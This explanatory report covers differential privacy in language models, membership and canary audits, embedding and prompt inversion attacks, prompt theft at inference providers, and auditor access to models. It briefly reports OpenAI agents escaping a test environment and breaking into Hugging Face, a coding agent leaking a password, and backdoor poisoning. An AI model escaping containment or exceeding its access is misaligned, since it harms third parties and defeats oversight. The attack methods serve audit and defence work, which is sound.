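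The same factor limits how much anyone can learn from a result. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a patient's file was in a clinic's training data. With ε = 2, the best test can raise that to only about 0.7%. A publisher who starts at 50% can reach at most 88%.

Ordinary training sometimes gives similar protection by chance. Banaei and colleagues tested OLMo 2, which was trained without differential privacy, and the result of their basic test stayed below the ceiling for ε = 2. Better thresholds raised the result far above that ceiling. Differential privacy limits even the best possible test on the most exposed record, while an experiment measures an average for the tests the researchers tried.

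### How noisy training works

In each training step, software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. The gradient is the direction to change the weights so the model predicts that example better. Ordinary training uses the average of these gradients to update the weights. An unusual example, such as the only page with a certain phone number, can have a large gradient and clearly affect the weights.

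The usual private method, DP-SGD, makes two changes. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed cap $C$, then adds random noise to the total:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \sigma C\,\xi\Big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the step size. $\xi$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The cap limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Choosing each batch at random adds protection because an outsider can't tell which steps used a given record. The developer calculates ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that an example is selected.

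The model can still learn patterns that many examples share. Thousands of pages with the same grammar push the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up while the noise stays the same size. This is why large batches help. In Google's *VaultGemma* announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without differential privacy. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data.

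### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per step. By those figures, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of its dataset.

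The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

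Google describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The gap with Gemma 3 is largest in the trivia scores, as one would expect from a method that limits what a model can learn from any one text.

To study this loss more closely, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles and used software to check the claims against the originals. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predates the articles and VaultGemma's probably includes them. The software often disagreed with human judges about which claims the source supported. But in a separate test, human judges also found more unsupported claims from privately fine-tuned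 models than from a non-private version.

Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model states something false in place of a fact it failed to learn, because noisy training spreads the next-token probabilities over more tokens, including wrong ones. A hospital that chose such a model to protect patients in the training data might give its current patients worse information.

Differential privacy also reduces what a model gains from fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new articles about AI. Without differential privacy, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. On science articles, fine-tuning with ε = 8 kept about a third of the gain. A developer using the AI articles would have lost the benefit of its data at ε = 8, even though the guarantee at that setting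 doesn't limit how well a membership test can do at a 1% false positive rate.

In another experiment, GPT-2 was trained on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ε of about 13 or less, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. These thresholds don't carry over to a model like VaultGemma, because noisy training needs a lot of data and this dataset was tiny. But the results do suggest that a private model will miss many facts that are public and harmless but rare.

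No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared in 2026. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page describes only the 1-billion-parameter model, and Ramesh and colleagues still used that model as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. Google has also been promoting private fine-tuning. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents a free library that lets developers fine-tune privately in a few lines of code. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, recommends private fine-tuning to companies that want to protect their own data from extraction.

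Private fine-tuning protects only the data a company adds. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that the original model may have memorised personal details from its pretraining data, and that calling the finished model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### When one person appears in many records

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Google's software splits long documents into sequences and packs short ones together, so a sequence may contain half a court judgment or six forum posts by different people. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

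The protection weakens quickly with repetition. If a person's details appear in $k$ sequences, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 1%, the ceiling on the true positive rate rises from 7.4% for one sequence to 54.6% for two, and with three there is no ceiling. A real test may perform far worse, but the guarantee no longer rules out success. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

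Two tests of memorisation illustrate the difference. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million randomly chosen training passages and found that it never reproduced the next 50, exactly or approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters.

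Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often it contained these passages. But one completion was the second half of a long code of random-looking letters and digits, which no model could have guessed. Their result is consistent with Google's guarantee, but it means that a person whose address appears on many sites gets much less protection than the small ε suggests.

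Sinha and McKenna say that protection for each user would be better where data clearly belongs to particular users. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails can do this by treating all of one customer's emails as a single record, but a developer that scrapes the web can't, because it doesn't know which pages are about the same person. The forum post in which somebody names a former partner is linked only to the writer's account, not to the former partner it harms.

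Reusing the data also weakens the protection. If a developer trains two models on the same records, each with ε = 2, the guarantee against someone who can query both weakens to ε = 4. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in models trained without differential privacy. In one experiment, raising the number of models an attacker could query from three to six, all trained on the same data, increased the AUC of a membership test from 0.656 to 0.782.

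Google trained VaultGemma on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models, which were trained without differential privacy and whose weights anyone can download. Someone looking for a record in that mixture can test Gemma 2 instead. VaultGemma therefore hardly makes the people in its training data safer, although it demonstrates how a developer could protect people.

### Testing the guarantee with canaries

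A mathematical guarantee holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. If a programmer applies the cap to the average of a batch instead of to each example, the model may train normally, but the stated ε will be wrong. Developers can look for such mistakes by attacking their own models with membership tests. The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and a successful test gives a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, there is an error somewhere.

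Panda and colleagues carried out such audits on fine-tuned language models. They made 1,000 canaries, put a randomly chosen half into the training data, and then guessed for 100 of them whether the model had trained on them. When each canary has an even chance of being included, a guess about it can be right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

if δ is negligible. That is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. A tester who gets 85 of 100 guesses right can therefore say with 99% confidence that ε is above 1.

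For GPT-2 models with a claimed ε of 4, the best audits showed that ε was at least about 1. The true figure may be anywhere between 1 and 4, because the proof may be too cautious or the attack too weak. These audits also couldn't have exposed a false claim, because even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99. To contradict a claim of ε = 4 with 99% confidence, a tester would need roughly 250 guesses, all correct.

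The choice of canary greatly affected the results. Developers commonly use random tokens, but on the private models these gave a lower limit of zero at 99% confidence, which is uninformative. The most reliable canaries ended in a token that appeared nowhere else in the data. On a small Qwen model trained without privacy, the test caught 49.6% of members with these canaries and 4.2% with random ones, both at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer that reports little memorisation based on random canaries may have used a weak test.

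Even good canaries failed when each appeared only about once in the private model's training. In the successful audits, each appeared about 100 times, so the method is better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

Defenders therefore need membership inference as much as attackers do, and a ban on developing it would leave them unable to check their own protection. Privacy advocates can also easily accept a canary audit, because the records are invented. The test requires only the finished model's token probabilities, so an outside auditor could run it without the weights. But the auditor would have to trust the developer to put the canaries in the training data, because a model trained without them would pass.

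### Noise on embeddings

An organisation can also add noise to an embedding before storing or sharing it. Whether this provides a privacy guarantee depends on how the organisation chooses the noise.

Tsai and colleagues developed a method that lets data owners choose what to hide, such as diseases or names. It compares the embeddings of sentences with and without the sensitive words to find which numbers change most, then adds more noise to those numbers and less to the rest. They tested it on hospital notes against vec2text, the standard inversion method.

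| Attribute in the notes | No noise | Equal noise on all numbers | Concept-aware noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |

*Share of sensitive words that the attack recovered, at ε = 10.*

Adding noise provides most of the protection, and aiming it at the sensitive numbers adds more. The 28% figure for sex overstates the protection. An attacker could guess correctly about half the time by tossing a coin, so the figure means that the inversion software failed to reproduce the word, not that the patient's sex is secret.

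This noise carries a formal guarantee, but a weaker kind than VaultGemma's. For two texts $x$ and $x'$, the permitted factor is

$$e^{\varepsilon \cdot d(x,\,x')}$$

where $d$ is the distance between their embeddings. At ε = 10, the factor is 2.7 for embeddings that are 0.1 apart and about 22,000 for embeddings that are 1 apart. The method therefore makes it hard to tell which of several similar texts somebody embedded, but may leave it easy to tell a cancer diagnosis from a dinner invitation. An ε of 10 here isn't comparable with an ε of 10 in training.

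Strong protection also damages search. On a collection of financial questions, ε = 10 cut the share of sensitive words recovered from 77% to 32%, but also lowered the search score from 33.6 to 23.5. At ε = 20, search worked almost as well as without noise, but the attack still recovered 53% of the sensitive words. The results depend on the attack, too. On another collection, at ε = 5, vec2text recovered only 4% of the sensitive words, while a much simpler program that guesses which words are present recovered 18%. Tsai and colleagues themselves warn that the method could give a false sense of security.

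*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, from August 2026, tested plain random noise with no stated ε and therefore no formal privacy guarantee. Earlier work had recommended this amount of noise because it stopped vec2text and barely affected search. It protected much less against an attacker who accounted for the noise. For texts of up to 32 tokens, token F1 was 77, compared with 87 without noise and 58 for a version of vec2text trained on noisy embeddings. Doubling the noise lowered the score only to 72. On medical exam questions, which the attacker had not trained on, the score was 77.

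The study didn't test its attack on concept-aware noise, so it doesn't show how well that method would resist it. But the figures in the table also come from particular attacks, and only the formula would still hold against a better attack.

Bell found the same weakness in noise added to a language model's activations. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one noise design meant to confuse an attacker who looks for the nearest match cut that attacker's success from more than 93% to 7%. An attacker who knew the shape of the noise could account for it and was right every time. An organisation that adds noise without a privacy guarantee should assume that attackers know how the noise was designed.

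### What private training leaves exposed

Private training limits what a model reveals about its training data. It doesn't protect a system prompt or a user's message, because the model receives these after training. Even if a hospital ran its chatbot on VaultGemma, anyone who obtained the chatbot's answers could try to work out what patients had typed. Recovering a prompt or inverting a language model's activations doesn't depend on what the model memorised, so both thieves and auditors can still use these methods.

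Developers can't easily extend the same protection to prompts. Differential privacy hides one record among many by limiting how much that record can change the output, but a chatbot's answer has to depend on the message it is answering. If a patient pasted in a biopsy report and it made almost no difference to the answer, the chatbot would be useless to that patient.

Some researchers instead alter the user's input before it reaches a cloud service, which protects the user from the company that runs the model. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) describes one such mechanism, with an added component to keep the answers useful. Training a model privately doesn't automatically provide this protection, which has its own ε and its own loss of quality.

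### Which audits survive

Differential privacy limits what a publisher can learn about whether VaultGemma trained on one short article, just as it limits what an insurer can learn about one patient, regardless of their reasons. If the article occupied a single sequence, the best possible test with a false positive rate of 1% would miss it more than 92% of the time. If a developer trained on stolen files under a strong guarantee, an auditor would have to look for evidence in the developer's data and records, because the model's outputs could reveal very little about any one file.

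Tests for larger works may still work, depending on what the developer counts as one record. A novel of 100,000 words fills about 130 of VaultGemma's sequences, so the guarantee doesn't prevent a test from detecting the whole book. The test might still fail in practice, because the noise weakens the trace of every sequence. A developer could also treat everything by one author as a single record. That would protect a person who had posted about an illness over several years, but it would also protect the developer from a novelist's test. Privacy advocates and rights holders therefore have opposite interests in how a developer defines a record.

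Differential privacy has little effect on audits of a model's general behaviour. An auditor can still ask a differentially private model thousands of invented questions and measure how often it gives dangerous advice or treats men and women differently. Backdoors planted with many examples should also remain detectable. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* altered 0.1% of the pretraining text, which would be more than 12 million sequences in a dataset the size of VaultGemma's. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one sequence, so it would neither reliably stop such a backdoor nor hide it from an auditor.

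Differential privacy can make some audits easier to permit. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot told customers they could complain to a regulator, across 200,000 support conversations. The company can count the conversations where it did and add random noise calibrated to ε = 1. The published figure will be within five of the true count more than 99% of the time. If the true count is 312, the auditor might receive 310 or 313, which is accurate enough to show that the chatbot almost never told customers this. But if the auditor asks the same question about a single conversation, the true answer is 0 or 1 and the noise is about as large as the difference between them, so the auditor can't reliably tell which it is. Google Research presented a differentially private framework for studying how people use chatbots in December 2025.

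If some customers have many conversations, the company has to protect each customer instead of each conversation. With a limit of 20 conversations per customer, it would need 20 times as much noise. That would noticeably distort a count of 312 but make little difference to a count of 30,000.

The auditor also can't keep asking questions indefinitely, because each answer uses up some of the protection. Ten questions at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10, which no longer limits what someone could learn about one conversation at a 1% false positive rate. The company can make each answer noisier or refuse further questions, so an open-ended search may have to stop before it finds anything.

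## Limiting what models reveal, and keeping records instead

Adding noise works for training data and for counts over many conversations, but not for the prompt behind a single answer. To protect prompts, a company can instead withhold the model's next-token probabilities and keep stored embeddings away from outsiders. Auditors then lose the same evidence as thieves, unless the company has kept the prompt and will show it to them.

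### What hiding probabilities achieves

Skapars and colleagues measured how much their search method, SODA, depends on the number of probabilities it receives. They used random prompts of one to three tokens on their smallest model and stopped each search after 1,000 steps.

| Probabilities shown for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
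| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

*Share of prompts recovered exactly.*

For an answer of 25 tokens, cutting the list from 50,257 probabilities to ten barely protects the prompt. Cutting it to one halves the success rate, and hiding that one as well brings it down to 15%. A short list protects one-word answers much better, because a longer answer makes up for what each list leaves out. (The slight fall along the bottom row must come from the search, since a longer answer can't contain less information.)

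Hiding everything is therefore worth doing, but recovery is still possible. The 15% figure applies only when the prompt is tiny and the attacker has the model's weights.

When a model's probabilities are withheld, auditors recover fewer prompts and can be less certain that those they recover are correct. With 25 tokens of text and no probabilities, 15% of the prompts that SODA reported as matches were wrong. When the researchers added only the top probability for each token, none of the reported matches were wrong, but the share of prompts that an attacker could recover tripled.

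### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's interface once returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. Morris and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a customer could boost a token until it appeared in the list, then correct for the known increase to get its original probability. With enough requests, the customer could recover the probability of every token.

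In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that such probabilities also reveal part of the model. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of weights of two small OpenAI models. These weights were the company's own secret, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The adjustments OpenAI lets customers make no longer affect the probabilities it returns. Carlini and colleagues also found that customers could extract the information without seeing probabilities if the service accepted adjustments, though this took many more requests.

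Some companies still return probabilities. Skapars and colleagues cite developer documentation that describes the feature for OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's limit has been 20 tokens per step. In the tests on the small model, a list of that length would have given SODA nearly all the information it needed.

A stranger can't ask OpenAI for the probabilities behind somebody else's answer, because the service returns them only to the customer who sent the prompt. The danger arises if the customer stores them or passes them on, perhaps believing they are harmless technical data. Skapars and colleagues therefore want agreements with users to state how a company stores and transmits these probabilities. This matters most for open models, since anyone who obtains the probabilities can also download the weights.

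If a provider returns no probabilities, outsiders can't run SODA or several other audits. Publishers can't check whether a developer trained on the random markers they planted in their articles, and outside auditors can't run canary tests of differential privacy.

An auditor can still estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. A provider that wants to stop this can limit requests. Such a limit would hinder anyone collecting millions of outputs to train an inverter, but a strict one would also hinder an auditor who needs a few thousand answers to compare a live chatbot with its published prompt.

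### Controls on stored embeddings

Embeddings are easier to hide because the people searching a database rarely need to see them. The software can compare embeddings internally and return only the matching documents, so users get no embeddings to invert with Vec2text.

The software also has to check who may read each document. If a clinic's chatbot searches every patient's notes no matter who is asking, its answer may reveal another patient's diagnosis without anyone inverting the model's outputs.

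A hosting company can also keep each customer's embeddings in a separate store with its own password, so that one stolen password exposes only one customer. Small stores may also be harder to exploit, because vec2vec failed when it had few embeddings to work from.

Encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk or backup. It does much less against an intruder in the running system, because ordinary search software has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Some schemes search disguised embeddings instead, but if the disguise preserves the distances between them, it still reveals which texts are similar.

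Under these controls, an auditor with permission to search can still look for a particular complaint. But if the company says it has deleted all its customers' messages and kept only harmless numbers, the auditor needs some of the embeddings themselves to test whether they are harmless. An auditor looking for the same fault across many customers needs access to each separate store, and if the customers hold the encryption keys, a customer with something to hide can refuse.

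### When the prompt is in a log

An auditor with a reliable log doesn't need inversion, because looking up a prompt takes moments and works for a prompt of any length. A good log also contains the system prompt in use at the time, any documents the software added, and the settings that determined how the model picked its tokens.

The auditor can check an entry by running the model on the logged prompt, if the company has kept that version of the model. If the original answer came with probabilities, the rerun should produce the same ones, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Matching text is weaker evidence, because many prompts can lead to the same text and a dishonest company could search for an innocent-looking prompt that does.

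Storing the probabilities in the log wouldn't prevent this, because a company that forges the prompt can recalculate the probabilities to match. The auditor needs something the company released at the time, such as probabilities returned to the user. A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches the log if anyone edits an entry afterwards. The fingerprint reveals no messages, but auditors can't use it to detect an entry that was false from the start or one that the company never wrote.

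So the provider still decides what the log contains. A log is also a far better target for thieves than a collection of answers, because they can read it without inverting anything.

### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reported evidence about how well providers guard prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) covers nearly two million prompts that contained canaries, which here were bait for anyone who read the prompts rather than markers for training data.

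Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Each secret went to only one provider, in a single request, so if somebody used it, the team knew which prompt that person had read and which provider had received it.

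The team found attackers inside three companies that run models for others. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until the team told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model processed them, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived.

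Some of the stolen prompts were marked Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The setting can limit how many old conversations an intruder finds, but the provider still has to process each prompt to answer it, and an intruder can copy the prompt at that moment.

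Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, some sellers logged what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Customers may not know that their prompts reach such sellers. The Hacker News reports that one of the stolen keys had passed through a different service, which quietly forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) explains that encryption doesn't prevent this, because each intermediary decrypts the prompt to decide where to send it next.

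The team also found that a Chinese laboratory's systems had opened secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to iMagazine. Links in prompts sent to American companies that host MiniMax's models received the same visits.

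MiniMax gave an innocent explanation, which the privacy community anoni.net summarises in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). Its security software had copied links from some requests into a log and automatically opened some of them. The company switched this off for the routes it had identified, deleted the links, and said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Even on this account, the company kept part of what customers had written under a setting meant to prevent this, and a private link can be the most sensitive part of a prompt.

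At least three providers were breached, and there may be more, because the test detects a thief only when the thief uses a secret. It would miss someone who copied prompts and only read them. The study also can't show what share of ordinary prompts attackers steal. But the providers were handling real requests alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

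OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew 125 model endpoints from its zero-retention option, some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the canary test to run continuously. Outside auditors could do the same, since they would need only their own prompts.

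Stored prompts leaked in the same period. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, had collected samples of their prompts during routine software testing and put them in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents accidentally published a password to the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples. Security researchers had planted decoy credentials in five of them. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second breach that month, at Fireworks AI, exposed some conversations with the assistant in the note-taking service Notion. Many of the people affected had probably never heard of Fireworks.

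Inversion therefore looks like a slow way to steal a prompt. An intruder at a provider gets every word of a message, however long, including any passwords and names. A company that hides its model's probabilities but lets unknown subcontractors handle its traffic is still exposed to this more likely kind of theft.

### Chats without a readable log

On 13 May 2026, Meta went further than promising not to store prompts by launching Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta says it can neither read nor save these conversations, which disappear by default (Jungco, 2026, *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*). The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a server meant to keep even the server's owner from seeing the data inside. Will Cathcart, who heads WhatsApp, said many people wanted answers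 on personal subjects but felt uneasy about sharing the details with a company.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that such questions should stay private but warned of a lack of accountability for the answers. If the assistant gives someone dangerous medical advice, for example, Meta has no log to search, and the conversation may also be gone from the person's phone. An auditor can still test the assistant with invented questions but can't look up what it told that person. If the person took a screenshot, the auditor has the answer and perhaps the question, but can't confirm either from Meta's records.

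Isolated servers have their own weaknesses. NEAR AI, another company that offers confidential processing, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in the software that runs its models. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The incident doesn't show that Meta's system has the same flaw, but it does show that users have to trust the software inside the protected area as well as the protection around it.

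A service could avoid some of this conflict by giving users a digitally signed copy of each conversation and keeping none itself. Someone who was harmed could then prove what the assistant had said, and nobody else's messages would be at risk. This wouldn't help if the user had deleted the copy or had misused the assistant themselves.

### The order for ChatGPT logs

If a company keeps logs, a court can make it hand them over. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI in New York and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. The order did not cover business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations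 ended that September.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026 and did not accept that she had to choose the least intrusive option.

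For the publishers, the logs are much better evidence than anything inversion could produce. They contain what people actually asked and what ChatGPT answered, and the conversations in which ChatGPT copied nothing help show how common copying was. But the people in the sample were not accused of anything and had no say. Removing names and addresses also doesn't make every conversation anonymous, since a detailed account of a divorce may identify the couple to anyone who knows them. Court restrictions on who may read the logs reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

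The order also shows that deleting a conversation may give users little protection. OpenAI had to keep conversations that users deleted in June 2025, even though those users had done everything the product allowed to remove them. A company can keep a log out of a court's reach only by never creating it, but then a user who later needs the log as evidence can't get it either.

### Where inversion is still useful

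Inversion is still useful when no log exists, when people run models on their own computers, or when nobody trusts the log. Its chances of success differ considerably between these cases.

Inversion is of little use with services such as Incognito Chat. An outsider usually has one answer, no probabilities, and often no access to the weights. The company has the weights but no more evidence than the outsider. If the company deleted the prompts but kept the probabilities for future investigations, that would be close to keeping the prompts when they are short.

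Locally run models suit the method better. Programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp let people run open models without sending their prompts to anyone else's server. iMagazine reports that Moore thinks running models on one's own servers is the only way to keep full control of the data, though many companies find it too expensive. The cheapest complete machine among his examples costs $6,950, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*.

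If someone uses such a model to write a threatening message, the investigator has no provider to ask but can use the same weights to search for the prompt. A screenshot may reveal some of the missing probabilities, because llama.cpp's interface can colour each word by its probability. Skapars and colleagues warn that this could create a new way to attack users. If the police have the computer, they should look for a saved conversation first.

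An auditor who doubts a log can test the logged prompt against the live chatbot, as with a published prompt. Searching for a missing line is worth attempting only if the answers differ, the company can't or won't explain why, and the auditor can get the weights and probabilities the search needs.

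## Who should hold inversion tools

An auditor who doubts a company's log needs the model's weights and probabilities, and somebody has to decide whether to grant access. Inversion programs are much harder to control, and a law restricting them to licensed auditors would come too late because some are already public. Skapars and colleagues published SODA's code and ran most of their tests on a single graphics card. Anyone can also download vec2text, the standard program for inverting embeddings.

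Companies and governments can still control the data that inversion programs work on, such as probabilities, embeddings and activations. A team that trains an inverter can also keep it private, as the vec2text team did with one of its own. But anyone who can pay for embeddings and computing time can train a replacement, so withholding an inverter only delays others. Nobody can take back the weights of an open model once people have downloaded them.

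The people who get access to this material should need it for a real investigation, have little to gain from a wrong answer, and be unlikely to leak what they recover. Someone must also be able to enforce limits on what they do.

### The developer alone

Skapars and colleagues think their security applications best suit developers auditing their own models, since SODA requires access to the weights. This is also the cautious choice for privacy, because the developer already processes its users' messages, so nobody new gets to read them, and the weights stay with the developer.

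A developer with logs rarely needs inversion and has a conflict of interest. It can choose which harmful answers to investigate and keep quiet about what it finds. It may also miss problems that occur only in real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests don't reveal.

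A recent inquiry at OpenAI shows how much control a developer can keep over outside investigators. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's reporting law didn't apply because it covers only a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

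### Outside auditors

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving auditors more access. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and cannot prove that a fault is absent by asking any finite number of questions. Backdoors are especially easy to miss. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

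With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, which is how SODA searches for prompts. The auditor can also look for evidence that a model cannot misbehave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, and this is stronger evidence than a thousand neutral answers would be.

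They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, source code and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logs as well. For someone investigating a harmful answer, this access may be more useful than the weights, because it can make inversion unnecessary.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and examines when more is required. Black-box tests carry fewer risks for the company, and they measure what the system does in use.

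Goyal and colleagues tried to answer that question by experiment. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the target model each one could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Their three tasks gave different answers:

- To estimate whether a model treats two groups differently, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
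- To detect a developer that secretly swaps in the model's response to a different input, access to activations was decisive.
- To detect lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, activations from a single layer made the crucial difference.

The first two tasks used small classifiers, and a better-designed auditor might do more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that auditors should justify the access they request for each task. Inversion needs more access than most audits, but the trade-offs are similar. SODA can make up for short lists of probabilities with a longer output, so a company that won't share long lists could offer more output instead.

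### What access auditors get now

In the EU, some developers have promised deeper access by signing the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the few companies with the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and must give those evaluators adequate access, which can include activations and token scores. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

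A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also leaves room for dispute over how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three defined levels of access and reports that evaluators often get days to test a model when they need weeks.

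Elsewhere, access still depends largely on the developer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An auditor who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient with the company.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors deep access without letting the weights leave the developer's computers. Auditors could send their own programs through a special interface, or work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors already work on site. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

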